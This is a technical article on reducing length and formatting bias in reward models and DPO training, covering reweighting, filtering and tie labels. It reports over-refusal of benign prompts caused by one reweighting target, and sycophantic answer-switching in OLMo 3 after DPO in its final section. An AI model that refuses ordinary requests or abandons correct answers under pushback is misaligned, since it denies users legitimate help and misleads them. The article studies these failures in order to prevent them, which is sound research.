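Better labels reduce bias only as far as the labellers can see past it. In the comments on *tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better*, a post about Moya and colleagues' paper, one commenter imagined a case where true quality is unavailable but a careful judgement has a correlation of 0.95 with it. The person who replied agreed that training on ties chosen by this judgement cannot make a model better than the judgement itself, though it can reduce the model's reliance on features that mislead hasty judges. The same limit applies to expert relabelling and matched-content tests, because a feature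 that impresses careful judges as much as hasty ones will look like quality in both methods.

### Length in the DPO loss

Developers who use DPO have a further source of length dependence, which comes from the loss. DPO's implicit reward for a response is a sum over tokens:

reward = β × sum of log(probability now / probability before training)

The constant β is often around 0.1. If training makes every token about 5% more probable, each token adds about 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 to the reward. A 50-token response then gains 0.25 and a 200-token response gains 1.0, although the change per token is the same.

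Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, argue that this sum overestimates the reward when the chosen response is longer and underestimates it when the chosen response is shorter. In their view, the overestimated pairs contribute more to training, which makes the chatbot verbose. However, a larger lead for the chosen response makes the update from that pair smaller, while more tokens make it larger. At the start of training, all implicit rewards are zero, so only the number of tokens matters. A conventional reward model gives each response a single score, so Lu and colleagues consider the problem specific to DPO.

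They tested this with UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 preference pairs. They trained a 13-billion-parameter chatbot on 27,000 pairs in which the chosen response was longer and, separately, on 27,000 in which it was shorter. They also tried a modified loss, SamPO, which randomly samples the same number of tokens from both responses before computing the sums. The table gives average scores on five benchmarks. The chatbot averaged 49.7 before this training.

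| Training pairs | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response longer | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Chosen response shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 |
| All UltraFeedback pairs | 52.0 | 52.8 |

With ordinary DPO, training on pairs won by the shorter response cut accuracy on an instruction-following test from 37% to 6%. Changing the loss but not the labels prevented almost all of the overall drop across the benchmarks, which is good evidence that the loss matters. The data matter too, since training only on pairs won by the shorter response encourages a chatbot to write too little, and some of the benchmarks need worked answers.

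Results on length are less consistent. In a fuller comparison with the same chatbot, answers averaged 262 tokens before training, 372 after DPO and 339 after SamPO, so the modified loss prevented about 30% of the growth. On a set of dialogues, a smaller model's answers averaged 250 tokens with DPO and 113 with SamPO. On a summarisation dataset, SamPO's answers were longer, at 70 tokens compared with 54 for DPO.

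Correcting too strongly for length can also make answers too short. In Lu and colleagues' tests, training with SimPO, which averages log-probabilities over tokens instead of summing them, produced dialogue answers averaging only 15 tokens. One answer was "Sure!", where the preferred response offered to provide links.

None of these datasets was balanced by length, so the experiments do not measure how verbose a chatbot would become if trained with DPO on balanced pairs. *Selective Tie Learning* describes changes to the objective and changes to the training examples as complementary. That seems right for DPO, because even with balanced labels, the two responses in a pair can still contribute different numbers of tokens to the loss.

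## Weighting pairs by their measured effect on the reward model

A developer can also set weights without naming a surface feature. The developer chooses some test pairs, then estimates how the reward model's loss on them would change if a given training pair counted slightly more. Training pairs that would lower the test loss get more weight, and those that would raise it get less. Balancing weights depend only on how well surface features predict the winner, so they can leave a bias in place or create a penalty. Measured effects can also reflect the content of each pair, but they depend heavily on which test pairs the developer chooses.

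### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the effect of one training example without retraining the model. For training pair i, it is

influence = −∇L_test · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ_i

Here ∇ℓ_i is the gradient of the pair's loss, which is how that loss changes with each of the model's parameters, and ∇L_test is the gradient of the test loss. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the training loss curves around the trained model. Where it curves sharply, one extra pair moves the parameters less. A positive influence means that counting the pair more would raise the test loss.

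Suppose each of 1,000 pairs has one response that is one unit longer than the other, and the longer one wins 622 times. A reward model whose score is b × length fits these pairs with b = 0.5. We test the model on a pair in which the shorter response is better. Counting twice one of the 622 pairs that the longer response won raises b by 0.0016 and the test loss by 0.0010. Counting twice one of the 378 pairs that the shorter response won lowers b by 0.0026 and the test loss by 0.0016. If the longer response were better in the test pair, both effects on the test loss would change sign.

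*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used this method to look for length-biased labels. The researchers took 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues and swapped about 1,000 labels to favour the longer response. They measured influence on a test set of 2,629 pairs in which the chosen response was helpful and short. Influence scored a swapped pair higher than an unswapped one 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for other scoring methods, such as distance from the test pairs. As few as 50 test pairs were enough, but they had to resemble the training data. With test pairs from a different dataset, the figure fell to 62%.

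They also applied the method to the original labels. People who checked the 100 pairs with the most harmful influence judged 47 mislabelled, 38 correct and 15 ties. Among 100 random pairs, they judged 13 mislabelled. Automatically swapping all 100 flagged labels would correct 47 and make 38 correct ones wrong, so the method looks more useful for choosing which pairs to send to experts. Some of the 38 were probably flagged because the winning response was short in every test pair, which makes a correct label favouring a long response look harmful too.

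There is less evidence that discarding harmful pairs helps. In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter reward model on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries, with 100 other pairs as the test. Removing the 10% of pairs with the most harmful influence raised accuracy on 1,000 held-out pairs by 1.5 points, which was not statistically significant. They did not measure length bias. They also left out the original posts to save compute, so the model could not compare a summary with its source.

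### How patterning sets the weights

Patterning, the method that Wang and colleagues tested, gives every pair its own weight. It works as follows:

1. Train a reward model on the unmodified pairs.
2. Continue training with random noise added to each step and a pull back towards the trained model. Save a copy of the parameters at intervals. Wang and colleagues saved 100 copies from each of four runs.
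3. Compute the loss of each copy on every training pair and on the Easy, Normal and Hard splits of RM-Bench, which vary style separately from correctness.
4. For each training pair and each split, compute the covariance between the two losses across the copies.
5. Choose a target, meaning the desired change in the loss on each split.
6. Solve for the pair weights that should produce those changes, and retrain from the start with them.

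The covariance in step 4 takes the place of the Hessian. Counting a pair more steers training towards parameters that give the pair a low loss. If the copies with a low loss on that pair also tend to have a low loss on Hard, then counting it more should lower the Hard loss. Wang and colleagues call the estimated effect a susceptibility:

χ = −Cov(loss on the split, loss on the pair − average training loss)

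A positive susceptibility means that giving the pair more weight raises the split's loss. Near a simple bowl-shaped minimum, the susceptibility is roughly proportional to the influence function.

Each pair then has three susceptibilities, one per split. Write χ_j for the list belonging to pair j, χ for the table of all these lists, and t for the target. The pair's weight is

w_j = 1 + α × χ_jᵀ (χχᵀ)⁻¹ t

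A pair gains weight if its effects on the splits match the target and loses weight if they oppose it. The middle term, (χχᵀ)⁻¹, corrects for overlap between the splits, which prevents double counting when, for example, most pairs that lower the Easy loss also lower the Normal loss. The constant α sets the strength of the correction. Many sets of weights could produce the same estimated changes, and this formula gives the set with the smallest sum of squared differences from 1.

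Here is a small example with only the Easy and Hard splits and four training pairs. The target is to raise the Easy loss by 1 and lower the Hard loss by 1.

| Training pair | Effect on Easy loss | Effect on Hard loss | Weight, α = 1 | Weight, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded answer beat a short one | −1 | +1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Short answer beat a padded one | +1 | −1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Better answer won, same style | −1 | −1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
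| Worse answer won, same style | +1 | +1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The last pair is mislabeled, but it keeps its full weight because it affects both splits equally. One of the targets below also lowers the Normal loss, which would tend to reduce the weight of such pairs.

With α = 3, the first pair's weight is negative. Training with a negative weight would increase the pair's loss, which has no upper limit, so the model could keep lowering the total loss by getting the pair more and more wrong. Wang and colleagues instead swap the two responses, as in their length-only test. If d is the original chosen score minus the rejected score, swapping gives a gradient e^d times as large as the negative weight would. The two gradients are equal at d = 0, but at d = 2 the swap's is about 7.4 times as large. They describe the rule as a heuristic and are still looking for a more principled one.

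### Results on Gemma 2 9B

Wang and colleagues trained reward models from Gemma 2 9B on Skywork's 2024 preference data. They removed 2,504 of the 77,012 pairs, leaving 74,508, because their software had cut off the text before the end of the prompt, which made the two responses identical. The results are averages over five random seeds.

The main target was (2, −1, −2) for the Easy, Normal and Hard losses, with α = 250. It made the model worse on Easy, where style and correctness agree, because a model that relies less on style should lose some of its advantage there. A milder version used (4, −1, −2) with α = 100. Another target used fifteen losses, with separate Easy, Normal and Hard losses for chat, code, mathematics, harmful prompts and benign prompts that sound harmful. It raised each Easy loss and lowered the matching Hard loss by the same amount, with α = 350.

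| | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench average | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Three losses, main target | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Three losses, milder target | 80.8 | 69.8 | 51.5 | 67.4 | 77.2 |
| Fifteen losses | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

The main target raised Hard accuracy by 14.2 points but lowered Easy accuracy by 14.0 points and the RewardBench 2 score by 1.4. With fifteen losses, Hard accuracy rose by 10.2 points and Easy accuracy fell by only 5.6, but the RewardBench 2 score fell by 4.3. Both Hard gains have a standard error of 1.2 points, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

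The main target raised accuracy on Hard but lowered it on Easy, and the RM-Bench average barely changed. Accuracy on Normal, where the styles match, fell by 1.5 points, so the model did not get better at judging content. The milder target seems better because it kept about two-thirds of the gain on Hard with half the loss on Easy and no measurable change on RewardBench 2.

All of these Hard scores are still low compared with the 86.5% of Skywork's V2 model of similar size.

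The overall scores also hide large differences between subjects. Each cell below gives Easy accuracy, then Hard accuracy:

| | Original data | Three losses, main target | Fifteen losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5 / 29.9 | 65.5 / 65.9 | 88.5 / 42.0 |
| Code | 73.0 / 29.1 | 73.2 / 29.4 | 70.9 / 31.2 |
| Mathematics | 88.7 / 21.4 | 77.3 / 35.2 | 71.5 / 44.1 |
| Harmful prompts | 99.1 / 96.9 | 92.8 / 99.8 | 98.3 / 97.7 |
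| Benign prompts that sound harmful | 96.3 / 74.9 | 52.2 / 89.1 | 94.6 / 84.7 |

With the main target, the gap between Easy and Hard disappeared in chat but did not change in code. One likely reason is that the weights acted mainly on length, and RM-Bench's code answers differ much less in length between styles than its chat answers do. The model was also right on only about 52% of Normal code pairs, so it could use little besides style to rank the answers.

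Of the surface features that Wang and colleagues measured, word count correlated most strongly with the main target's weights, at −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of their variation. Bullet points and numbered lists correlated weakly and negatively with the weights, and these correlations almost disappeared among the 17,029 pairs whose responses differed by fewer than 30 words. The main target therefore did little to correct for formatting itself, although RM-Bench varies both formatting and length. With fifteen losses, even the correlation with word count was close to zero.

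The fifteen-loss target also changed the data more, reversing the labels of 18% of the pairs (about 13,500), compared with 5% (about 4,000) for the main target. If the weights are roughly normally distributed and reversed pairs count at their absolute weight, the effective sample size is about 67% of the dataset with the fifteen-loss target and about 78% with the main target.

### The refusal failure

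The main target's worst side effect was on benign prompts that sound harmful, where the correct response is an answer and the incorrect one is a refusal. Accuracy on these prompts fell from 96.3% to 52.2% for Easy pairs and by 16.8 points for Normal pairs. A chatbot trained with such a reward model could learn to refuse ordinary requests.

Wang and colleagues suspected training pairs in which a long, helpful answer had beaten a short refusal. They searched the responses for phrases such as "I cannot help" and compared the average weights:

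| Training pairs | Number | Average weight | Share with a negative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 74,508 | 0.97 | 5.3% |
| Refusal rejected, chosen answer more than twice as long | 2,112 | 0.27 | 27.3% |
| Refusal rejected, chosen answer one to two times as long | 587 | 0.67 | 19.8% |
| Refusal rejected, chosen answer no longer | 767 | 1.07 | 2.6% |

The 2,112 pairs in the second row had lost almost three-quarters of their weight. More than a quarter of them, about 580 pairs, had their labels reversed, so they taught the model to prefer the refusal. Nearly all of the 2,112 came from WildGuard, a safety dataset, and all but one of those WildGuard pairs had harmless prompts.

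Length accounts for about 60% of the reduction in the refusal pairs. This estimate comes from another 10,153 pairs in which the chosen response was more than twice as long as the rejected one, but the rejected response was not a refusal. Their average weight was 0.56. The rest of the reduction is specific to refusals. It follows from the target, because RM-Bench's Easy split includes pairs in which a long answer to a benign prompt beats a short refusal, and raising the average Easy loss means doing worse on those pairs along with all the others.

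To test the explanation, Wang and colleagues reset the 2,112 weights to 1, kept the rest, and retrained. The fall on Easy benign prompts shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the fall on Normal ones from 16.8 to 4.5. The gain on the whole Hard split was slightly larger than before, at 14.6 points, and the loss on RewardBench 2 was the same. Resetting under 3% of the weights also raised the RM-Bench average to about 68.1, above the score with the original data. This is strong evidence that these pairs caused most of the fall on Easy and Normal benign prompts, though something else must explain the 13 points still lost on Easy ones.

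Length balancing also caused more failures where the longer response was better, and Lamparth and colleagues report the same for reward models with a separate output for length. Giving each pair its own weight lets a developer search for the pairs responsible and restore them.

The fifteen-loss target avoided the problem without resetting any weights because it treats benign prompts separately. Accuracy on Easy benign prompts fell by only 1.7 points. Resetting the weights gave a larger gain on Hard and a smaller loss on RewardBench 2, but it left overall Easy accuracy lower (76.7% against 82.0%) and the RM-Bench average slightly lower. Resetting also requires someone to notice the failure and identify the pairs that caused it.

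### Using the weights on other models

Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips. With 400 saved copies and 74,508 pairs, step 3 alone requires computing about 30 million pair losses. Trying another target on the same splits requires retraining the reward model, but it can reuse these measurements.

Reusing the weights for other models would spread this cost. Wang and colleagues applied the weights from Gemma 2 9B to three other models without measuring anything new. The table shows changes in percentage points from each model's own results on the original data:

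| Model | Main target: Easy | Hard | RewardBench 2 | Fifteen losses: Easy | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | −17.7 | +16.0 | −3.2 | −9.3 | +8.3 | −6.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −14.0 | +14.2 | −1.4 | −5.6 | +10.2 | −4.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −16.0 | +13.6 | −2.2 | −1.1 | +6.7 | −4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.1 | +2.8 | −0.6 | −3.9 | +1.9 | −4.8 |

The weights worked about as well on the smaller and larger Gemma models as on the original one. A developer could therefore measure susceptibilities on a medium-sized model and use the weights to train a large one from the same family. On Llama, the gains on Hard were small enough to be due to chance, given standard errors of 1.6 and 1.1 points.

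The fifteen-loss weights nevertheless lowered Llama's RewardBench 2 score by 4.8 points, about as much as they lowered the Gemma models' scores. This suggests that relying less on style does not fully explain the drop. The thousands of reversed labels may have damaged the data for any model, but no experiment tested this directly.

Wang and colleagues compare patterning with SteerRM, a method that suppresses formatting features inside a trained reward model without retraining it. SteerRM's largest gain on Hard was 10.3 points in its main setup, and 13.2 when its developers used samples from RM-Bench to pick the features. On a Llama-based reward model, SteerRM gained 9.2 points in its main setup, far more than the borrowed patterning weights did. The comparison is rough because the two methods started from different reward models.

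### Is the improvement real?

The method computes its weights from the same 1,327 RM-Bench prompts used to evaluate it. The gain on Hard therefore shows that the method can change the losses it targets, but it may overstate how much style bias would fall on new prompts. The results on other models have the same weakness, since they also use RM-Bench. A fairer test would compute the weights from half of the prompts and measure accuracy on the other half.

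Wang and colleagues looked at RewardBench 2 scores when choosing the targets and the value of α. Although the benchmark has different prompts and responses, its results may therefore look slightly better than they would on a fresh benchmark. RewardBench 2 also does not pair plain and elaborate versions of each answer, so it can measure how much patterning hurts performance but is little help in measuring how much bias remains. They did not train a chatbot against the new reward models, so nobody knows yet whether its answers would become less padded.

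The corrections were also much larger than the theory covers, since susceptibilities describe the effect of very small changes in the weights. At the strength used for the main target, the formula predicts that the average Hard loss will fall by about 2, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge is comparable to the loss itself. They treat the formula as a guide to the direction of the correction and found the strength by trying several values. The random sampling in step 2 has no firm theoretical guarantee for networks of this kind.

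It is also unclear whether patterning beats ordinary balancing. The length-only weights did far worse, but they were not a fair test of balancing. Balancing weights need only a regression on surface features, which takes very little compute compared with 2,000 GPU-hours. A developer who already knows that length is the problem has good reason to try them first.

### Weights for whole datasets

Another way to use test losses is to learn one weight for each source of pairs. *DORM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for a mixture of five public datasets. During training, the method alternates between updating the reward model using the current weights and adjusting the weights to lower the loss on a separate validation set with reliable labels.

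Each example's weight starts from exp(u − γq), where u measures how much the model's predictions vary when random parts of the network are switched off, and q measures how far those predictions are from the label. Examples start with more weight if their predictions vary a lot, and with less if their predictions vary little but are far from the label. A penalty keeps the learned weights close to these starting values. The reward model predicts ratings on several scales, so it does not use the Bradley–Terry loss.

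Zhang and colleagues trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 50,000 examples, with another 10,000 for validation, and it scored 91.5% on RewardBench. Ordinary training on all 60,000 scored 85.6%. The method scored 89.4% without the special starting weights, so about two-thirds of the gain came from the validation loss. Each pass took about 3.5 hours with the method instead of 2.4. On a smaller model, the method's advantage grew from 2.7 points to 3.6 when they deliberately reversed 10,000 training labels.

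These experiments measured overall accuracy and resistance to wrong labels. They did not test whether the reward model relied less on style, and one result suggests that it might not have. OffsetBias is a dataset built to counter style bias. In one of its pairs, a single sentence on reducing water pollution is preferred to a long, formatted list of ways to reduce air pollution. DORM cut the average weight of OffsetBias from 0.16 to 0.06, treating it as unreliable, while patterning raised the weights of its pairs. The two methods used different models and data, but their results most likely differ because of the choice of tests. Ignoring style improves a model's score on RM-Bench's Hard split, but it may not on a general validation set.

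A single weight per dataset also cannot correct an imbalance within that dataset, because it multiplies the pairs where the longer response is preferred and the pairs where the shorter one is preferred by the same amount. If the longer response is preferred in 60% of the pairs in one dataset and 70% in another, no positive weights can bring the overall figure below 60%. Reaching 50% would take a third dataset in which the shorter response is usually preferred, as it is in the published examples from OffsetBias.

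## Removing or relabelling pairs decided by style alone

Weighting a whole dataset treats all its pairs alike. A developer can instead check each pair and remove or relabel those whose responses differ only in style. The two responses in such a pair give the same useful information, make the same mistakes and follow the prompt equally well, but differ in length, formatting or tone.

When the longer response wins, style alone may not have decided the pair, because that response may also have been better. In the earlier example about boiling an egg, the sixty-word answer included a tip about eggs straight from the fridge. The label may be right if that tip was useful, but it could only reflect style if the answer had left the tip out.

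### Sorting pairs into four groups

Suppose a developer has 1,000 pairs. A regression on surface features scores one response in each pair higher, usually the longer or more heavily formatted one. The developer then checks whether the two responses differ in substance.

| | Content check finds a difference | Content check finds none | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Favoured response won** | 430 | 220 | 650 |
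| **Favoured response lost** | 230 | 120 | 350 |

Most of the 430 pairs in the first cell should stay, since style and substance may have favoured the same response. The 230 pairs below them are especially useful because the plainer response won and the content check found a possible reason. The obvious candidates for removal are the 220 pairs in which the response favoured by style won without any difference in substance.

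All 340 pairs with equal substance should get the same treatment, whichever response won. Removing only those 220 would leave 120 pairs in which the plainer response won, and training on these would teach the reward model to penalise length and formatting. Their labels cannot reflect substance either, since the annotators may have preferred brevity or chosen at random.

Removing all 340 leaves 660 pairs, and the favoured response still wins 65% of them, so filtering does not balance a dataset. Some of that 65% may come from longer responses being better, and some from annotators who let style outweigh a real difference in content. Suppose the content check rates the losing response higher in 60 of the 430 pairs that the favoured response wins and in 20 of the 230 that it loses. Deleting these 80 pairs lowers the favoured response's share only to 64%, while flipping their labels lowers it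 to 59%.

### How detection goes wrong

A language model can do the content check. It helps to strip the Markdown, hide the original label, and ask the model to list every claim, step or error that appears in only one response. The model then decides whether any of these would matter to the person who wrote the prompt. Repeating the check with the responses swapped exposes judgements that depend on their order.

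The check can fail in two ways. A judge biased toward length may count a restatement as a new point, and so miss pairs decided by style when the padding is most persuasive. A developer can measure this failure by giving the judge padded copies of the same answer. The judge may also overlook a small but important error, such as the single wrong word in the RM-Bench answer about Schrödinger's cat, and rate the responses as equal. A developer can measure this with answers that contain a planted error.

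If the judge correctly flags 80% of the 340 equal pairs and wrongly flags 10% of the other 660, it flags 338 pairs in total. Of these, 66 (about 20%) contain a real difference.

The surface regression can help decide which pairs the judge should review. Pairs with large predicted advantages matter most, because equally good responses with no surface differences provide little information about style. Selecting pairs by the size of the predicted advantage, regardless of which response won, avoids removing only one side's wins.

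Asking several judges reduces random errors but not the errors they share. For the Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models, Liu and colleagues asked several strong language models to judge each pair repeatedly, then combined the answers within and across models. In an early experiment, filtering with these judges alone raised the average benchmark score by only 0.1 points. They also tested two of their 2024 reward models as filters. People agreed with 72% of the labels that the better model kept and 61% of those it flipped. Combining the two models did not improve agreement, which was 71% and 60%.

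Human relabelling works better when annotators get help. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues started from a reward model that averaged 71.0. Data checked by annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the average to 71.4. Giving annotators notes on the task and on what a good answer needed raised it to 72.1, and the full protocol, with search engines and other tools, raised it to 74.2. Labelling every pair carefully is expensive, but a few hundred from each of the four groups are enough to estimate how often a cheaper check fails. Annotators need the option to call two responses equal, or they will have to choose on style.

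### Confidence-based truncation

A reward model's confidence is easy to measure but doesn't reliably indicate why a response won. Singhal and colleagues used it in 2023 to try to reduce length bias. They measured confidence as each pair's average score difference during training, then trained a new model on the low-confidence pairs, about half of the data.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
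| Reward–length correlation, all pairs | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Reward–length correlation, truncated data | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Accuracy, all pairs | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy, truncated data | 58.8% | 59.5% | 77.2% |
| Chatbot's win rate against the one trained with all pairs | 44% | 44% | 50% |

The correlation with length fell substantially only on Stack, where accuracy also dropped to the level of always choosing the longer response. Chatbots trained with the new reward models did no better than those trained with the original ones, and did worse on two datasets.

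Pairs with similar confidence can need different treatment. A reward model's confidence can be high because one response is much longer or because one is plainly correct, and truncation removes both kinds of pair. A score difference near zero can mean that the responses are equally good or that the model cannot distinguish a right answer from a wrong one. Most pairs in these datasets had differences near zero, so low confidence does little to identify which pairs were decided by style.

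### The curation of Skywork-Reward-V2

The largest published example of filtering existing preference data kept 26 million of 40 million pairs. The filter was meant to catch wrong labels of any kind, so it would remove a pair decided by style only if the judges disagreed with the label.

Liu and colleagues worked in two stages, the first of which covered about a million pairs in eight rounds. In each round, people labelled some pairs under the full protocol, and the team used these to find the current reward model's mistakes. For each mistake, the team retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. Language models then labelled the retrieved pairs, with human-labelled examples in their prompts. People fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs.

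The second stage used no new human labels. If the best reward model from the first stage agreed with a pair's label, the pair did not have to be relabelled. Otherwise, the language models judged it. A second reward model, trained only on the human-verified pairs, provided another check on the labels.

An experiment on an early version of the data, which had 16 million pairs in total, helps separate the effect of filtering from the effect of having more data. The scores are averaged over several benchmarks.

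| Training data | At the start | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, original labels | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered without human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, plus flipped pairs | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Without filtering, eight rounds of extra data raised the score by only 2.2 points. Human-guided filtering raised the final score by a further 6.8 points with fewer pairs, so the amount of data cannot explain that gain. In the second stage, adding another 12 million unfiltered pairs produced a model no better than the starting one.

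Flipping the labels that the filter rejected added another four points. This gain is harder to interpret, because flipping also returns discarded pairs to the training set. Without human guidance, flipping added only 0.3 points in the final round. Flipping helps only if the filter is accurate. People agreed with 92% of the final filter's flips, compared with 57–61% of the flips from the two older reward models.

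The benchmark averages do not show how much of the improvement came from weaker style bias. The gap between Easy and Hard accuracy on RM-Bench measures this more directly. The first three models here trained on the same 26 million pairs:

| Model | Easy | Hard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 90.3 | 54.8 | 35.5 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 91.9 | 70.1 | 21.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 97.0 | 86.5 | 10.5 |
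| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, with flipped pairs added | 97.6 | 93.5 | 4.1 |

The smallest model still relied heavily on style after training on the filtered data. A model that cannot judge content well has little besides style to rely on, even if the labels are good. The two larger base models also differ a lot, although they are the same size. Adding the flipped pairs raised Hard accuracy by 7 points but accuracy on pairs with matching styles by only 1.9 points, so the extra data seem to have reduced style bias more than they improved the judgement of content. The comparison does not separate the effect of better labels from the effect of more pairs.

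Wang and colleagues describe this kind of curation as industry practice but point out that high-quality preference data are expensive. However, higher quality reduces the number of pairs needed. About 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

### Deleting, flipping or tying a pair

A developer who has found a style-decided pair can delete it, flip its label or keep it as a tie. The loss formula from the first section shows how these differ. With d for the original chosen score minus the rejected score and t for the label, the loss on a pair is

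−t log σ(d) − (1 − t) log σ(−d)

The derivative of the loss with respect to d is σ(d) − t. Training lowers the loss, so it pushes d in the opposite direction, with strength t − σ(d). A positive push widens the chosen response's lead.

| Treatment | Push at d = 0 | Push at d = 1 | Push at d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the label (t = 1) | +0.50 | +0.27 | +0.12 |
| Delete the pair | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Make it a tie (t = ½) | 0 | −0.23 | −0.38 |
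| Flip the label (t = 0) | −0.50 | −0.73 | −0.88 |

Keeping the original label on a pair trains the reward model to keep widening the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' scores. Deleting the pair removes that pressure but doesn't correct a preference for length learned from other pairs. Relabelling the pair as a tie trains the model to bring the two scores together until they are equal. Flipping the label trains the model to score the originally rejected response higher, even when the scores are already equal.

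If the score is a weighted sum of features, training on a pair changes each weight in proportion to t − σ(d) times the difference in that feature between the two responses, where t is the target probability that the first response is preferred and d is its score minus the second's. Two responses of equal quality don't differ in the quality feature, so labelling them a tie changes only the weights on surface features. The tie label also prevents both of the ways Moya and colleagues found that such features gain weight.

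An example shows how much the choice can matter. The annotators described earlier favour the longer response by 1 logit and the better response by 2. In half of the pairs, one response is better, and it is equally likely to be the longer or the shorter one. In the other half, the responses are equal in quality, and annotators prefer the longer one 73% of the time. The reward model's score is a weighted sum of quality and length, and the length gap is the same in every pair.

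| Treatment of the equal pairs | Length bias learned (logits) | Chance given to the longer of two equal responses |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original labels | 1.00 | 73% |
| Delete them all | 1.00 | 73% |
| Delete only those the longer response won | −0.12 | 47% |
| Make them all ties | 0.29 | 57% |
| Flip those the longer response won | −1.19 | 23% |

Deleting every pair of equally good responses does not change the length bias the model ends up with, because the annotators' preference for length also affects the remaining labels. It may still help in a short training run, because it reduces the average length gap between chosen and rejected responses by about a third, so early updates push the model less strongly towards rewarding length.

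Deleting only the pairs that the longer response won leaves the data nearly neutral on length here, but only by luck. The same rule would create a length penalty of about 2 logits with the earlier annotators who judged only content, because the longer response was better in 75% of their unequal pairs. Flipping the labels overcorrects in both cases, and makes sense only when the losing response was better in substance.

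Relabelling pairs decided by style alone as ties cut the bias from 1.00 to 0.29 logits. Some bias remains because the pairs with unequal content still train the model to reward length. A more flexible reward model could also learn to ignore length when the content is equal and still reward it when the content differs.

Labelling a pair as a tie by mistake does more harm than deleting it by mistake. If the shorter answer contains an error that the content check missed, the tie trains the model to ignore such errors. It is safer to use ties only for pairs that several careful checks show to be equal, and to delete the doubtful ones.

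If training software accepts only winners and losers, a developer can represent a tie by including the pair in both orders, each with half the weight, or by choosing the winner at random. The random choice gives the same average gradient but adds noise. Ties also raise the minimum training loss. Each has a loss of at least 0.69, so if a third of the pairs are ties, the average loss cannot fall below about 0.23.

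### Which ties help most

A tie has no effect when the reward model already scores both responses equally, so a small set of well-chosen ties can provide most of the benefit. *Selective Tie Learning* tests this by rewriting the winning response to change only its irrelevant features, then labelling the original and the rewrite as a tie. This adds new text, unlike relabelling existing pairs, but the selection rule could apply to either method.

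The simplest way to choose ties is to train a model on the original pairs, score both responses in every candidate tie, and keep the ties whose scores differ most. Under the paper's assumptions about how the irrelevant features vary, the expected benefit of a tie with score difference m is proportional to m × tanh(m/2). A tie with a difference of 2 therefore has about 12 times the expected benefit of one with a difference of 0.5.

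The main experiments used DPO to train a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks. One was a hotel task like that of Moya and colleagues, with seven irrelevant details that tended to go with the better hotel. The other was to prefer safe responses, which usually had more emojis than unsafe ones. Both patterns reversed in the test. With 500 ties, accuracy was:

| Task | Ties with the largest score differences | Random ties |
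|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 92.1% | 74.6% |
| Emojis | 68.4% | 59.3% |

In the hotel experiment, 300 selected ties did better than 750 randomly chosen ones. In a small neural reward model trained on artificial features, 500 selected ties did better than 1,500 randomly chosen ones. A more elaborate selection rule based on influence functions needed much more computation and did no better overall.

These results are encouraging for ties in general, but the tasks were unusually clean because the researchers knew which features were irrelevant and could change them without altering anything else. In ordinary preference data, a large score difference between two supposedly equal responses may instead reflect a difference in content that the content check missed. Selecting the pairs with the largest differences would then include mistaken ties along with the most useful ones. It would be wise to have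 people check a sample of the selected pairs before using them.

### When no single pair is to blame

Filtering relies on the bias being concentrated in pairs that someone can identify. In a study of sycophancy in OLMo 3, an open language model, the signal was spread through the data instead. Sycophancy is not a surface feature that a simple count can measure, and the study trained a chatbot with DPO rather than training a reward model, but the way the signal spread is still relevant to style.

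In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked chatbots factual questions they could answer correctly, then challenged the answers with remarks such as "Are you sure?" The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards. Yet the roughly 260,000 preference pairs used for DPO contained no obvious examples of this behaviour. Only 11 involved a user correcting a fact, and in those both responses did as the user asked.

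To find the responsible pairs, the researchers compared the model's internal activations before and after DPO. They ranked each pair by how closely the difference between its two responses matched the change in activations. Removing up to 60,000 of the highest-ranked pairs, 23% of the data, only weakly affected sycophancy. In earlier work on a different unwanted behaviour, removing 30,000 pairs chosen by the same method had reduced that behaviour by 63%.

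A poor detector could also explain this failure, but other results suggest that the signal was spread across many pairs. About 75,000 random pairs from one half of the dataset were enough to produce the full level of sycophancy. In that half, a large Qwen model wrote every chosen response and a small one wrote every rejected response. The large model was more than 20 times as likely as the small one to give in to a challenge. When Blank and colleagues swapped all the labels in this half, training on it reduced sycophancy to 0.6%.

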